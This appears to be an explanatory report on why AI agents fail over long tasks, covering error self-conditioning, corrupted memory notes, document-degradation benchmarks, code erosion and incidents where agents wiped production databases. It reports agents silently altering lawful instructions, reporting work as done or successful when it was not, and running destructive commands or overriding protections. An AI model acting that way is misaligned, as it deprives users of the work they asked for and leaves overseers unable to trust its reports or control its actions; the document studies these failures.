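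How fast accuracy falls depends on the difficulty of each step. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), Qwen3 models of the same sizes accurately kept a counter that only goes up by one where the running sum had failed. The sum is harder because it requires a lookup and a two-digit addition on every turn.

The running sum is also much simpler than an agent's work. It has one correct action per turn and no tool results that might expose a mistake. Sinha and colleagues say that good performance on it is necessary but not sufficient for long tasks, and that further training might change their results.

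### Repeated mistakes in agent tasks

Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in more realistic tasks. They read existing notes on why agents had failed on three benchmarks: ALFWorld (household chores in a text-based simulation), GAIA (research questions) and WebShop (a simulated online store). They estimated that about 48% of failures on ALFWorld, 20% on GAIA and 33% on WebShop resembled self-conditioning, with the agent repeating its earlier mistakes. In one WebShop run, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results.

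The resemblance doesn't show that the earlier mistakes caused the later ones. An agent that lacks the skill for a task will also fail at it repeatedly, and nobody reran these attempts with the earlier mistakes removed.

*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that agents built on small models became more likely to repeat a tool call after seeing it fail. The main cause was that the text of the failed call stayed in the context, where the models could copy it. When the error message quoted the call, as Python's error reports do by default, the likelihood of a repeat roughly doubled. Each further failure of the same call made another repeat even more likely.

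The largest of these data sets comes from HORIZON, the benchmark in Wang, Bai and colleagues' *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (April 2026). It contains 3,132 runs on web browsing, operating-system, database and simulated robot tasks, and 1,995 of those runs failed. To study the effect of task length, the researchers added necessary steps to short tasks or joined several together. Success rates fell steeply as tasks got longer. On the robot tasks, GPT-5-mini's rate fell from 93% at the shortest of four lengths to 41%, 26% and 7%, and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 96% to 26%, 11% and 4%.

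A language model then sorted the failures into seven categories. One, history error accumulation, covers small early mistakes that persist in the agent's working state and distort later steps. For example, an agent prepares a table for analysis but forgets to exclude deleted records, and every later analysis uses the table and produces figures that are too high.

This category accounts for 0.1% of the 1,282 operating-system failures, or one run, and none of the failures in the other three domains. Inherited errors are surely more common than that, since Wang, Wen and colleagues typically found several links between an error's origin and its symptom. The low count is probably due to the labelling. Wang, Bai and colleagues' rule for their example runs assigns each failure to the cause nearest its turning point, and considers accumulated errors only after more immediate causes. Under such a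 rule, following a bad plan for 50 steps counts as a planning error, and the shop's agent's mistake counts as a false assumption.

They also conclude that the mix of failures changes with length, with planning and memory failures becoming dominant in longer tasks. Their published breakdowns are by domain and by model, however, and not by length, so they don't show such a change. The differences between models are large. Planning errors made up 65% of failures for GPT-5-mini and 47% for Claude Sonnet 4, while memory limits made up 18% and 2%. (Some of the captions attribute the same runs to older models.)

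Agents in the runs also lost correct information. One agent read that a cancelled order had cost $365.42, left the page, and later returned to the order history to look for the figure again. An agent can keep a false belief and lose a true one in the same run, because what stays in its context depends on what the agent or its harness repeats, whether or not it is correct.

### Have reasoning models solved the problem?

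Leading agents now run on models that reason before they act, and the Qwen3 thinking models were immune to planted errors in the running sum. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test of whether self-conditioning was limited to an earlier generation of models. They gave 11 reasoning models problems in mathematics, science, code and puzzles, either alone or with one or two incorrect solutions in the context, and told the models to verify each solution before writing their own.

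Most of the models did worse with a wrong solution in the context. The table shows the average score for each of five of them across four sets of competition mathematics problems, with each set weighted equally.

| Model | Accuracy with the problem alone | With one wrong solution in the context | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96% | 94% | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 86% | 83% | 3 |
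| gpt-oss-120b | 61% | 47% | 14 |
| Qwen3-32B | 52% | 36% | 16 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 51% | 18% | 33 |

Qwen3 thinking models thus ignored wrong totals but not wrong solutions. This may be because a wrong total is a single number that the model can skip, whereas a wrong solution is a whole argument about the problem, and the instructions required the model to read it. Cheng and colleagues kept only problems that good open models sometimes got wrong, so the falls are probably larger than on a typical set of problems.

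The objection is largely right for the strongest models, at least in mathematics. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro lost little on average and nothing on some sets, and part of that loss could be chance, since there were only 60 problems in all. Cheng and colleagues did not test these two models on the other kinds of problem.

The weaker models did not always recover after recognizing the mistake. Scores still fell substantially on most tasks when the prompt stated that the solution was wrong. When the models themselves correctly rejected the solution, Nvidia's Nemotron models largely recovered, but gpt-oss-20b remained far below its normal accuracy. In the Game of 24, a puzzle that asks for an expression equal to 24 using four given numbers, the models' new answers were closer in structure to the wrong solution than answers written without it. An agent that notes that the previous step was wrong may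 therefore still be influenced by that step.

Cheng and colleagues trained gpt-oss-20b to start over after finding an error in a solution, which helped in part. On one set of problems, the model's accuracy when shown a wrong solution rose from 17.5% to 40.6%, compared with 51.9% when shown no solution. On the other three sets it rose by 2 to 7 points, and the model also became worse at using correct solutions. Having the models first filter the wrong solutions to keep only the useful steps recovered much of the lost accuracy in most cases, but took at least twice as much computation.

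*Reasoning Cache* (2026) offers more encouraging evidence about summaries. Models worked on problems in stages, each time continuing from a summary of their earlier reasoning. They most often responded by verifying the results in the summary, and next most often by trying a different approach. But a model can check a mathematical result by deriving it again from the problem, whereas an agent can't determine by reasoning alone whether a shop's old database used cents. Once the sample rows are gone from its context, it has to check the database again.

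Better reasoning is thus most useful while the evidence is still in the context. Even then, an agent that chooses only one step at a time may not recover. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) found that such agents rarely recovered from an early wrong move, even in fully predictable environments, while agents that compared the outcomes of longer sequences of moves consistently did.

### Notes that outlive the task

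Many agents also have long-term memory, a store of notes that later tasks can use. Suppose the shop's agent ends its task by saving the note "the old order system stores amounts in dollars". At the end of the month the owner discovers the inflated sales and has the database corrected, but nobody thinks to correct the note. In spring the owner asks the agent for last year's revenue, which exists only in a backup of the old database. The agent retrieves its note and reports a hundred times the true figure. It had the false belief before the new run's first step, and nothing in that run shows how the belief arose.

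*Replicating Belief, Not Bits* (2026) points out that ordinary database recovery restores the rows but leaves the faulty reasoning in the agent's context. It proposes rolling back the agent's beliefs together with the data.

Few agent systems support rollback. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks. Of these, 269 deal with retrieving stored information and 200 with writing it, but only 87 deal with checking it and 66 with forgetting it. Just 27, or 6%, include any form of rollback, whether reverting a stored fact, compensating for a half-finished task or undoing an effect in the outside world, such as a payment. Undoing outside effects is the rarest of these. The survey covers mainly research publications, so commercial products may do better or worse.

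To reverse the decisions that followed from a bad note, someone has to know which decisions those were. Ding and colleagues say a system would have to store information with each note, including its source, when the agent wrote it and who or what authorized its use. It would also have to link each action to the notes that justified it. Most memory systems explicitly store only the content. The shop's owner could delete the false note, but would have no list of the reports and refunds that relied on it.

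Common ways of maintaining memory can make this worse. Summaries save space by dropping sources, and a summary can do well on recall tests even without the details needed to check it. Correcting a fact seldom changes the summaries and other notes derived from it, so the agent may later find both the right and wrong versions. Some systems let rarely used notes fade, which helps clear out outdated trivia but would protect a false note that the agent uses often.

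Correcting only the agent's beliefs can also do harm, as stated in the title of *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026). If someone had deleted the line about dollars from the shop agent's context at step 120, the new database would still have listed the mug at $1,250.00. With no record of the assumption behind the import, the agent could easily have taken that for the real price.

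## Corrupted files and other work the agent builds on

A new session starts with an empty context, but the files are as the last session left them. Suppose the shop's owner opens a new session on the 25th and asks an agent to add 8% sales tax to the imported orders. This agent has never read the line about dollars, so it takes the 1250.00 in the mug's row as the price, adds $100 of tax, and taxes the other orders the same way. Each calculation is correct for the number in the row, but every tax figure is a hundred times too high. A $1,250 mug might make the agent suspicious, but nothing in the database would explain the price.

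Something similar happens when one agent hands its results to another. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) studied search agents that were refused access to web pages. An agent working alone answered about 73% of the affected questions correctly. When a coordinating agent left the searching to a second agent and received only that agent's final response, accuracy on such questions was 52–54%. The coordinating agent never saw which source had failed, so it had no reason to try another. That may explain only part of the gap, because the delegated searches also met more refusals.

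Records of progress can also mislead later steps. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) introduced errors into a stored record of which bookings an agent had finished. A false "already done" mark ruined all six episodes in which it was the only error, in both settings tested. An agent that reads the mark skips the booking, and usually nothing later in the task prompts it to return. Losing the mark for a finished booking was less harmful, ruining two of seven episodes in one setting and five of seven in the other.

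### Twenty edits to one document

In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) measured how well documents stay intact over a series of such sessions. Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, has 310 test environments in 52 domains, including accounting, recipes, crystallography and sheet music. Each environment contains a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, usually five to ten editing tasks, and related documents that are not needed for the tasks.

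Checking an edited document normally requires an expert to write the correct version first. Laban and colleagues avoided this by pairing each edit with its reverse. In one environment, the model splits the ledger of the non-profit Hack Club into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back into one ledger in date order. If both edits are perfect, the result matches the original. Ten of these round trips make 20 edits. Each edit is a new session in which the model sees only the current files and the next instruction, so an error can reach a later session only through the files.

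A program for each domain compares the result with the original and gives a score from 0 to 100. For a recipe, the ingredients and the steps each count for 40% of the score and the tips for 20%. Writing 0.2 kg of butter instead of 200 g doesn't lower the score, but changing 200 g to 800 g lowers it considerably.

All 19 models lost content. The table shows six of them.

| Model | Score after 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits | Runs that lost 10 or more points in a single round trip |
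|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 50% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 61% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 72% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96% |

After 20 edits, the three best models had lost an average of 25% of their score, and all 19 models had lost an average of about 50%. A single edit by one of the top three lowered the score by about 2% to 3%. IT Brew misread the 25% as a frequency when it reported in *can you block the breach* that the top models corrupted data "about one-quarter of the time". The figure also isn't the share of words that were wrong, since one bad quantity can lower the score by several points.

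A model's score after one round trip (two edits) poorly predicted its score after ten. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after two edits but were 16 points apart after 20.

Python code was the main exception, with 17 of the 19 models preserving it almost perfectly. Laban and colleagues call a model ready for delegated work in a domain if it still scores at least 98 after 20 edits. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, met that standard in only 11 of the 52 domains. Models did better on repetitive, highly structured text than on ordinary prose. In single round trips with GPT 5.2, science and engineering files averaged 97.3, structured records such as ledgers 91.5, and everyday documents 89.9. Laban and colleagues relate this pattern to earlier findings that models are strongest in fields where a program can check answers during training.

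### Missing content and changed content

If the shop's import had dropped 300 orders, the row count at step 150 would have shown the loss, but it couldn't show that amounts were wrong. Missing content makes a file shorter and changes its totals, so a reviewer can often notice it without knowing what the file should say. To find a changed value, the reviewer has to compare it with its source or recognize that it is implausible.

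Laban and colleagues counted entries to estimate how much of each model's loss in score came from missing content and how much from wrong content. If a ledger starts with 100 entries, ends with 95 and scores 80, the five missing entries account for 5 points of the loss and wrong entries account for the other 15. In the 38 domains where such counts make sense, missing content accounted for 70–73% of the loss for GPT 4o and GPT 5 Nano, two of the weakest models, but only 22–27% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The better models did less damage, but a larger share of it was wrong content, which is hard to see.

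The size of that shift is uncertain. If a model drops five entries and invents five others, the number of entries stays the same, so the whole loss registers as changed content. When Laban and colleagues instead labelled individual failures by type, missing content made up between 28% and 43% of failures for every model, so weak and strong models differed much less by this measure.

Even a direct comparison with the original misses much of the damage. Laban and colleagues gave GPT 5.4 the original and the edited document and asked it to rate how closely their meanings matched. Its ratings correlated at 0.63 with the scores from the domain programs. Among documents whose length had changed by no more than 20%, the correlation was 0.47, so the ratings explained less than a quarter of the variation in the scores. The agent in the next session has a harder task, because it has no original to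 compare with unless someone has kept earlier versions of the file.

Some changes are deliberate. In *I Know Better Than You*, AlShikh (2026) gave 15 models 145 lawful business requests, such as drafting payment terms that the parties had already negotiated. Claude Opus 5.5 silently weakened or altered the instructions in 42.8% of cases and Claude Fable 5.2 in 29.7%, compared with 5.8% for the other 13 models together. When AlShikh challenged 65 of the Claude models' changes, the model admitted in about three quarters of cases that it had substituted its own judgment. Deliberate or not, such a change is hard for the contract's next reader to notice, because the terms read well and only the original request would reveal it. The Claude models are newer than any in DELEGATE-52, so stronger models do not necessarily change less.

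### A few large losses

Scores averaged over hundreds of runs fall smoothly, but individual documents' scores don't, because most round trips leave a document nearly intact and a few do great damage. Laban and colleagues counted a round trip as a critical failure if it lowered the score by at least 10 points. They attribute about 80% of the total loss to these failures, which is the low end of their results: the share was 81% for GPT 5.4, 86% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and 97% for GPT 5 Nano.

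Critical failures lowered GPT 5.4's score by an average of 26 points per run. Only 55% of its runs had a critical failure, so those runs lost about 48 points each to such failures, while the other 45% lost relatively little. Someone who checks the document after one or two sessions will therefore probably find it in good order and learn little about how it will look after ten more sessions.

Losses built up more slowly than the compounding formula predicts for a constant rate. GPT 5.4 kept 94.3% after one round trip. Keeping the same share each time would leave 0.943¹⁰, or about 56%, after ten round trips, but it scored 71.5%. The same calculation gives 55% for Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 73.1%, and 72% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 80.9%. GPT 5.4 lost 5.7% of its score in the first round trip, 4.0% of what remained in the fourth, and 0.8% in the tenth.

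The formula is less accurate over longer series. Laban and colleagues extended the test to 100 edits for four models. A constant rate of loss would have left GPT 5.4 with 5%, but it still had 58.7%. It lost 27 points in the first 20 edits and only 14 more in the next 80. The losses continued, though, and Laban and colleagues saw no sign of them stopping.

The slowdown occurs partly because most environments have fewer than ten pairs of edits, so later round trips reuse earlier ones. In a separate experiment on 50 domains, GPT 5.4 scored 87.1 after repeating a single pair ten times, compared with 66.9 when it worked through different pairs in turn. Each new kind of edit seems to introduce its own mistakes, while repeated edits mostly apply to content that has already come through the same edit intact.

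Repetition can't be the whole explanation, because the loss per round trip fell from 5.7% to 4.0% over the first four, when every edit was still new. Some documents are also more fragile than others. Critical failures occurred in 13.9% of GPT 5.4's runs in the first round trip. At that rate, 78% of runs would have had one by the tenth, but only 55% did. Among runs with no critical failure in the first nine round trips, about 4% had one in the tenth. If the fragile documents fail early, the remaining ones are mostly Python files and others the model handles well, so the average risk falls, as it does with a mix of easy and hard tasks.

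Heavily damaged documents also have less intact content left to lose. Among edits that led to scores below 20, about 8% could no longer be made because the content they referred to was missing or garbled.

The slowdown is partly a product of the test. Real jobs keep bringing new kinds of edits, and Laban and colleagues expect greater losses from a version with no repeats. On the other hand, each session began without the earlier conversations in its context, so the models could not pick up errors from their own past replies, as they do in self-conditioning.

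### Longer files, irrelevant files and tools

GPT 5.4 did worse on longer documents. Laban and colleagues cut five long documents down to several sizes and had the model make the same edits to each. After 20 edits, the versions of about 1,000 tokens scored 91.4 on average, and those of about 10,000 tokens scored 59.9. Each additional 1,000 tokens lowered the score by about 0.7 points after one round trip and 3.6 points after ten. The harm from length therefore grew more slowly than simple addition would predict, since ten losses of 0.7 points would total 7, although Laban and colleagues describe it as a snowball effect. With only five documents, the results for any single size are noisy.

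Irrelevant documents also did more harm over time. Without them, GPT 5.4 scored 0.4 points higher after two edits and 6.3 points higher after 20. Three older GPT models scored about 3 to 8 points higher without them after 20 edits. Someone who ran only a short trial could easily conclude that extra files in the folder don't matter.

In all these tests the model wrote out the whole edited document, so it could change any line, including lines unrelated to the edit. Laban and colleagues also tested four GPT models with a simple harness that let them read, write and delete files and run Python. All four did worse with it, even though a program can alter one column and leave the rest alone. After 20 edits, GPT 5.4 scored 68.3 with the harness and 71.5 without it, and the average drop across the four models was 6 points.

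The comparison probably favors the tools more than it appears to. With tools, a model could leave the irrelevant documents unopened, and GPT 5.4 opened only 16% of them. Without tools, it had to take in all of them. A fairer comparison may therefore be with its score when there were no irrelevant documents, which was 77.8.

However, the harness was weak because it had no command for replacing a single passage, which many coding agents use to avoid rewriting a file. A model could do the same with a short Python script, but GPT 4.1 used code alone for 10% of its edits and GPT 5.4 for 45%. Most of the other edits involved writing out files directly. The benchmark also excludes tasks that a short program could complete, such as sorting a spreadsheet, on the grounds that nobody would delegate them to a language model. Shops do delegate such tasks to agents, and the tools would help most with those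 tasks.

### What the scores leave open

After the paper drew wide attention, the researchers clarified its scope in Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. They describe the benchmark as a stress test of work with little human checking between steps. It does not measure whether the model completed a task or satisfied a user, and its simple harness does not represent products built for a particular kind of work. They put the loss for strong models at 19–34% over 20 edits, and under 1% for Python. They also state that production systems can reduce the damage with repeated checks and specialised tools, which is plausible, but the note gives no measurements of such systems.

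A round trip can't show whether the forward or the reverse edit did the damage. It can also reward an incomplete edit, since a half-split ledger is easier to put back together. GPT 5.4, acting as a judge, found that models carried out only part of the instruction in about 17% of edits, so the scores may be somewhat too high. *WordInferBench* (2026) avoids this problem for Word documents by scoring the requested change separately from the preservation of everything else.

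Models have improved quickly. The November 2024 version of GPT 4o scored 14.7 after 20 edits, and GPT 5.4, released 16 months later, scored 71.5. However, GPT 5 did slightly worse than the older GPT 4.1. All the models in the study now have successors.

Current models do very well on single office tasks. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) tested agents on 52 tasks in Excel, Word and PowerPoint, which they saw only as screenshots. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 each scored 98%, and about 2 points more when they used code instead of the browser. Agents lost most of the remaining points by misreading values, and usually reported the work as done anyway. The tasks were separate, so nothing carried over between them. If ten such tasks in a row each damaged 2% of the same file, 82% of it would be left intact, close to Gemini 3.1 Pro's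 score on DELEGATE-52. With code tools the loss would be close to zero, which suggests that the choice of tools matters a lot.

Other comparisons of harnesses give mixed results. *LEDGER* (2026) maps which parts of a document depend on which others and shows the model only the parts relevant to an edit, so the model doesn't have to rewrite the whole document. On its own benchmark, this raised the consistency of edited documents from 56% to 76%. In *APEX-Accounting* (2026), switching harnesses changed Claude Fable 5's score by less than a point but raised Grok 4.5's by 7.5 points. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) ran Claude Opus 5.5 on hard coding tasks in three harnesses, and the model passed between 36 and 38 tasks in each. A good harness seems to help most when the model is weaker or the documents are long. None of these comparisons passed one file through a long series of sessions, so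 they don't show how much of the loss in DELEGATE-52 a better harness would prevent.

### Code that has to grow

Agents preserve Python well, but programs usually have to be extended over time, and code that passes every test can still be a poor basis for the next feature. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) studied this by having agents extend their own programs. It has 36 problems, each with three to eight stages, for a total of 196 stages. At each stage the agent receives a new specification and the code from the previous stage, but none of the earlier conversation. The specification describes only what the program should do, so the agent chooses the design. The agent can't see the tests.

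In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches source code. The tool only has to handle Python files at the first stage, but the second stage adds JavaScript and C++, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java. An agent that wrote rules for Python throughout its first version has to rework them at both later stages, while one that kept the language-specific parts separate can add a part for each language. The two versions may pass the same tests at the first stage.

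None of the 15 models solved any problem from beginning to end. GPT 5.5 did best, passing every test at 14.8% of the stages. The tests at each stage include all those from earlier stages, so one early mistake can make every later stage fail. Counting only the new tests, GPT 5.5 passed 55 stages (28.1%). At 26 of those, the program still failed an older test, either because an earlier mistake was still there or because the new code had broken something.

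The average cost of a stage rose 2.2-fold from the first to the last. Poor early design probably contributed, but so did the larger programs and harder requirements of later stages. To separate these causes, a study would need to compare these costs with those of the same agent extending a well-designed version of the program.

Orlanski and colleagues also measured the state of the code directly. Their main measure, structural erosion, is the share of a program's complexity found in functions with more than ten independent paths through them. A function's complexity is its number of paths multiplied by the square root of its length in lines. A function with 20 paths and 100 lines has a complexity of 200, and one with 5 paths and 25 lines has a complexity of 25. A program with one function of the first kind and eight of the second has an erosion of 50%.

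Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs. In one run, the main function in Claude Opus 4.7's program grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages. The agent had replaced a standard way of reading the user's options with its own loop, which repeated the same pair of branches for each of seven options. The share of redundant or duplicated code also rose in about three quarters of runs. Duplication makes an early mistake harder to correct. If the shop's agent had copied its assumption about dollars into twelve scripts, someone would have to find all twelve, instead of changing one function that every report uses.

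Human-written code also erodes, but more slowly. Erosion averaged 34% across 473 open-source Python projects, compared with 68% for the agents' code, and it rose over time in 53% of the projects. The agents' erosion grew about five times as much per stage as the typical project's did per sampled change. These units are not quite equal, since a stage adds a whole feature and a change to an established project may be a few lines.

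Part of the problem may be that agents tend not to remove code. *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human* (2026) examines this tendency and cites the company GitClear's analysis of 623 million code changes, in which edits that removed or updated code more than a year old fell by 74% after 2023. Many people and tools contributed to those changes, so the drop can't be attributed to agents alone. But if people and agents mostly add code and rarely revise it, early decisions stay in place longer.

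Results decline similarly on other benchmarks that chain an agent's work. Orlanski and colleagues cite EvoClaw (Deng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 98 linked software milestones on which pass rates fell from 80% to 38%.

Orlanski and colleagues tried to improve the agents' code with two prompts, one that listed bad habits to avoid and another that required a written plan first. On three GPT models, the first prompt lowered average erosion by 34–58%. With either prompt, quality generally still declined from stage to stage, and cost per stage rose by 12% on average. The cleaner programs passed slightly fewer stages in full, by 2.4 points with the first prompt and 3.6 with the second. If untidy code were the main reason that later stages fail, cleaner code should have raised the pass rate. Over three to eight stages, then, wrong behaviour left over from earlier work may matter more than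 poor structure, whose effects could take longer to appear.

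## Mistaken migrations and other changes to live systems

Nobody relied on the documents and programs in the last section's experiments. A live system, such as a shop's order database, is in use while the agent changes it or soon afterwards, so a mistake can reach customers before anyone reviews the work. The best-known accidents are deletions, which people notice quickly, but a migration that keeps every record and gets the values wrong can stay hidden for much longer.

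### Why a wrong migration looks successful

A migration changes the structure of a database or moves its data to another one. In *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, Madden (2026), who works for the migration tool maker Prisma, describes a traditional migration as a file of commands that run in order, with no verification. Madden writes that an agent's goal is "a green exit code", the signal that a command finished without an error. The shop's agent got that signal at step 90. Database software reports an error when a command breaks a rule, for example by naming a table that doesn't exist, but writing 1250.00 in the mug's row doesn't break any rule.

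The row counts matched too, at 30,000 in each database. This is evidence that the import neither lost nor duplicated orders, but the counts would also have matched if the import had assigned every order to the wrong customer.

The values also had the right type, since the new column holds numbers with two decimal places, such as 1250.00. A narrower column might have caught the mistake by luck, but designers usually allow larger amounts. If the column's maximum were 9,999.99, the database would have rejected the first order of $100 or more, which the old system stored as at least 10000.

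Even a wrong data type doesn't always cause an error. *The Feature That Has Never Worked* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes an app that should have changed its display when a concert started. One code change made the database return times as text, and a later one made the program expect time values. The conversion failed without a message. The program kept running on schedule, found no concerts and did nothing for two days. Nobody noticed because the only symptom was that the display didn't change. The mismatch would have been just as hard to notice whether a person or an agent had introduced it.

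The last reason is that nobody reads the damaged field. After the switch on the 20th, the shop's staff work with new orders, whose amounts are correct. Nobody needs to look at what a customer paid in March until the owner opens the month-end report. The detection delay depends on when someone next needs the data. If a customer had returned an old mug on the 22nd, the software would have offered a refund of $1,250, exposing the error that day. An error in a field used only for the annual tax return could have gone unnoticed until the following spring.

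Newer tools run more checks, but often of the same kind. In Prisma 8, each operation in a migration carries its own tests. Madden's example adds a column for phone numbers, testing beforehand that the column is missing and afterwards that it exists. The shop's "amount" column would pass a test like that, because it exists. Madden also announces a service that will try out a migration on a copy of the live database, so that users know "with certainty" whether it is safe. That claim is too strong, because the shop's import would have succeeded on a copy for the same reasons that it succeeded on the live database.

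### Gemini CLI and the missing folder

In July 2025 Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent. According to the AI Incident Database's *Report 6120* (2025), Gupta asked it to rename the folder it was working in and move the contents to a new one. The agent couldn't rename a folder from inside it, so it tried to create the new folder first. The command apparently failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked. The same kind of mistake led an agent to build a website in the wrong folder in the run that Zhao and colleagues studied.

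Every later command depended on the new folder, but the folder had never existed. The agent ran commands to move the files into it and reported success. The problem surfaced in the same session, when Gupta looked for the folder and couldn't find it. The agent then tried to bring the files back from the missing folder, but Gupta recovered nothing. The damage was limited to a directory set up for experiments.

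The false assumption about the folder is well supported, but how the files disappeared is less certain. Gupta explains that moving a file to a folder that doesn't exist in Windows renames the file instead, so each file took the same name and replaced the one before it. Gupta wrote this analysis with the help of AI and admitted to knowing almost nothing about the Windows commands. In a discussion on frontpage, a site that mirrors the forum Hacker News, one reader objected that Windows refuses to move several files to a single name. Another pointed out that the overwriting should have left one file with the new folder's name, but no such file appeared in the agent's output.

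### Claude Code and the wrong list

*How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* is Alexey Grigorev's first-hand account of a longer chain of mistakes. Grigorev, the founder of DataTalks.Club, which runs online data engineering courses, was using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to move another website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. The agent used Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes servers, databases and other cloud resources. Terraform records the resources it manages in a state file, and without that file it operates as if none of them exist.

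Grigorev made the first mistake. The new site shared a Terraform setup with the course platform, which saved perhaps $5 to $10 a month, but the agent had advised against sharing it. Grigorev had also recently changed computers and left the state file on the old one. When the agent ran Terraform on the evening of 26 February 2026, it began creating resources that already existed. Grigorev saw the long list of resources, stopped the agent and told it to delete the duplicates.

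This first mistake had surfaced almost at once, but the clean-up introduced another. While the agent was deleting duplicates, Grigorev copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer and pointed the agent to it. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the whole course platform. It then proposed running Terraform's destroy command, reasoning that Terraform had created the duplicates and could remove them more cleanly. That would have been reasonable with the state file the agent had started with, but with the old one in place, the command deleted the production database, the servers and the network.

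Grigorev discovered the deletion at about 11 p.m., after finding the course website down. Two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboards were gone, including a table with 1,943,200 rows, and so were the automatic backups. AWS support found a snapshot that Grigorev couldn't see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, an interview with Grigorev, adds that the agent was running in a mode that skips permission requests. A request might not have helped, since Grigorev read the agent's proposal, found it logical and let it continue. Neither he nor the agent read the state file, which listed the course platform.

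### Claude Opus 5 and the spare database

The third case took only about ten minutes. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026), a Claude Opus 5 agent was repairing the database structure of a developer's personal website on 28 July 2026. It had full access to the production database and ran a Prisma command that compares two versions of a database's structure.

Older versions of Prisma need a spare database for this, called a shadow database. Madden explains that Prisma wipes the shadow database at the start of every run, without asking, and then replays all the earlier migrations in it. The agent supplied the address of the production database as the shadow. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame") that Prisma reset all 22 tables, which held nearly 130 entries about software tools, the settings for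 21 comparison pages, and the site's users and reviews. Prisma rebuilt the structure from an outdated folder of migrations, so two newer tables, for blog posts and access keys, were not recreated.

The agent itself noticed the mistake and within minutes interrupted its routine reports to check for damage. It then told the developer what it had done. Backups restored part of the data, and the developer rebuilt much of the rest from other sources.

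In the headline, Antipov attributes the loss to the agent mistaking production for a test environment, which is an inference from the command. The agent may instead have known the address was for the production database and assumed that a command named "diff" only reads. Clearly labelling the production database would help with the first mistake but not the second.

A similar accident had already happened in April at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. An agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database and its backups with a single request to the hosting company. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reported that the deletion took nine seconds and that the agent later said it had guessed which environment its command would affect. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reported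 that the outage lasted 30 hours.

### The belief and the command that exposed it

In all these cases, the mistake was a false belief about what the destructive command would affect. Wisp's *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe* describes an agent at the software company that picked up the production database's address from a settings file in its working folder. The agent then wiped the database with a command that would have done no damage to a local one.

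| Case | What the agent took to be true | Command that acted on it | First clear sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | The new folder exists | Move the files there | The user can't find the folder |
| Claude Code and Terraform | The state file lists only duplicates | Destroy everything on the list | The course website is down |
| Claude Opus 5 | The database is a spare, or the command only reads | Compare structures, using a shadow database | The agent stops to check for damage |
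| The invented shop | Amounts are in dollars | Import 30,000 orders | The month-end report |

How soon an agent's false belief surfaces depends heavily on which command the agent runs because of it. If Grigorev's agent had kept deleting the duplicates one at a time, probably nobody would have learned that it was wrong about the state file. The shop's agent runs a command that adds rows and deletes nothing, as a successful import would, so its error is harder to notice.

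A tool can sometimes expose an agent's false belief before it causes harm. Prisma 8 stores a marker in each database that records the version of its structure, and it won't run a migration planned for another version. An agent that connects to the wrong database therefore gets an error, unless the test and production databases are at the same version. The marker also can't show whether a value of 1250 means dollars or cents, because it records only the structure's version.

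Madden blames such losses on the tools, not the agents. Prisma has an interest in this argument, since it is promoting a version without the dangerous commands, but people do make the same mistakes. On the forum archive Answer Overflow, a user with about 800,000 records describes an agent wrongly changing a database's structure. While trying to repair it by hand, the user was asked for a shadow database and temporarily changed the connection address. Customers then reported missing tables, probably because the user had made the same mistake as Claude Opus 5.

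The argument fits Grigorev's case less well, because Terraform's destroy command is supposed to delete everything on its list, and someone has to make sure the list is right. Agents also tend to override protections that keep them from finishing a task. Madden notes that older tools' error messages often name the option that bypasses the warning, and cites a case in which an agent asked to add one field ended up dropping 87 tables.

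### Quick to notice, hard to repair

In September 2026 a developer reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. The agent was rebuilding a test environment that contained junctions, which are Windows links that look like folders but lead to files stored elsewhere. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* explains that the agent mistook the links for ordinary folders and followed them into the live project.

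The speed didn't make the loss easier to repair, because the deletion also damaged the project's Git repository and left the files' earlier versions unrecoverable. Other developers criticised the lack of a copy on another machine. Grigorev's database was restored in full because AWS still had a snapshot.

The shop's owner notices nothing for ten days, but dividing the imported amounts by 100 still restores them exactly. If the import had instead rounded each amount to the nearest hundred dollars, the new database would no longer contain the true figures, and the owner would need the old database or the receipts. How long an error goes unnoticed does not itself determine whether the data can be recovered, although old backups often expire in the meantime.

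### What incident reports can show

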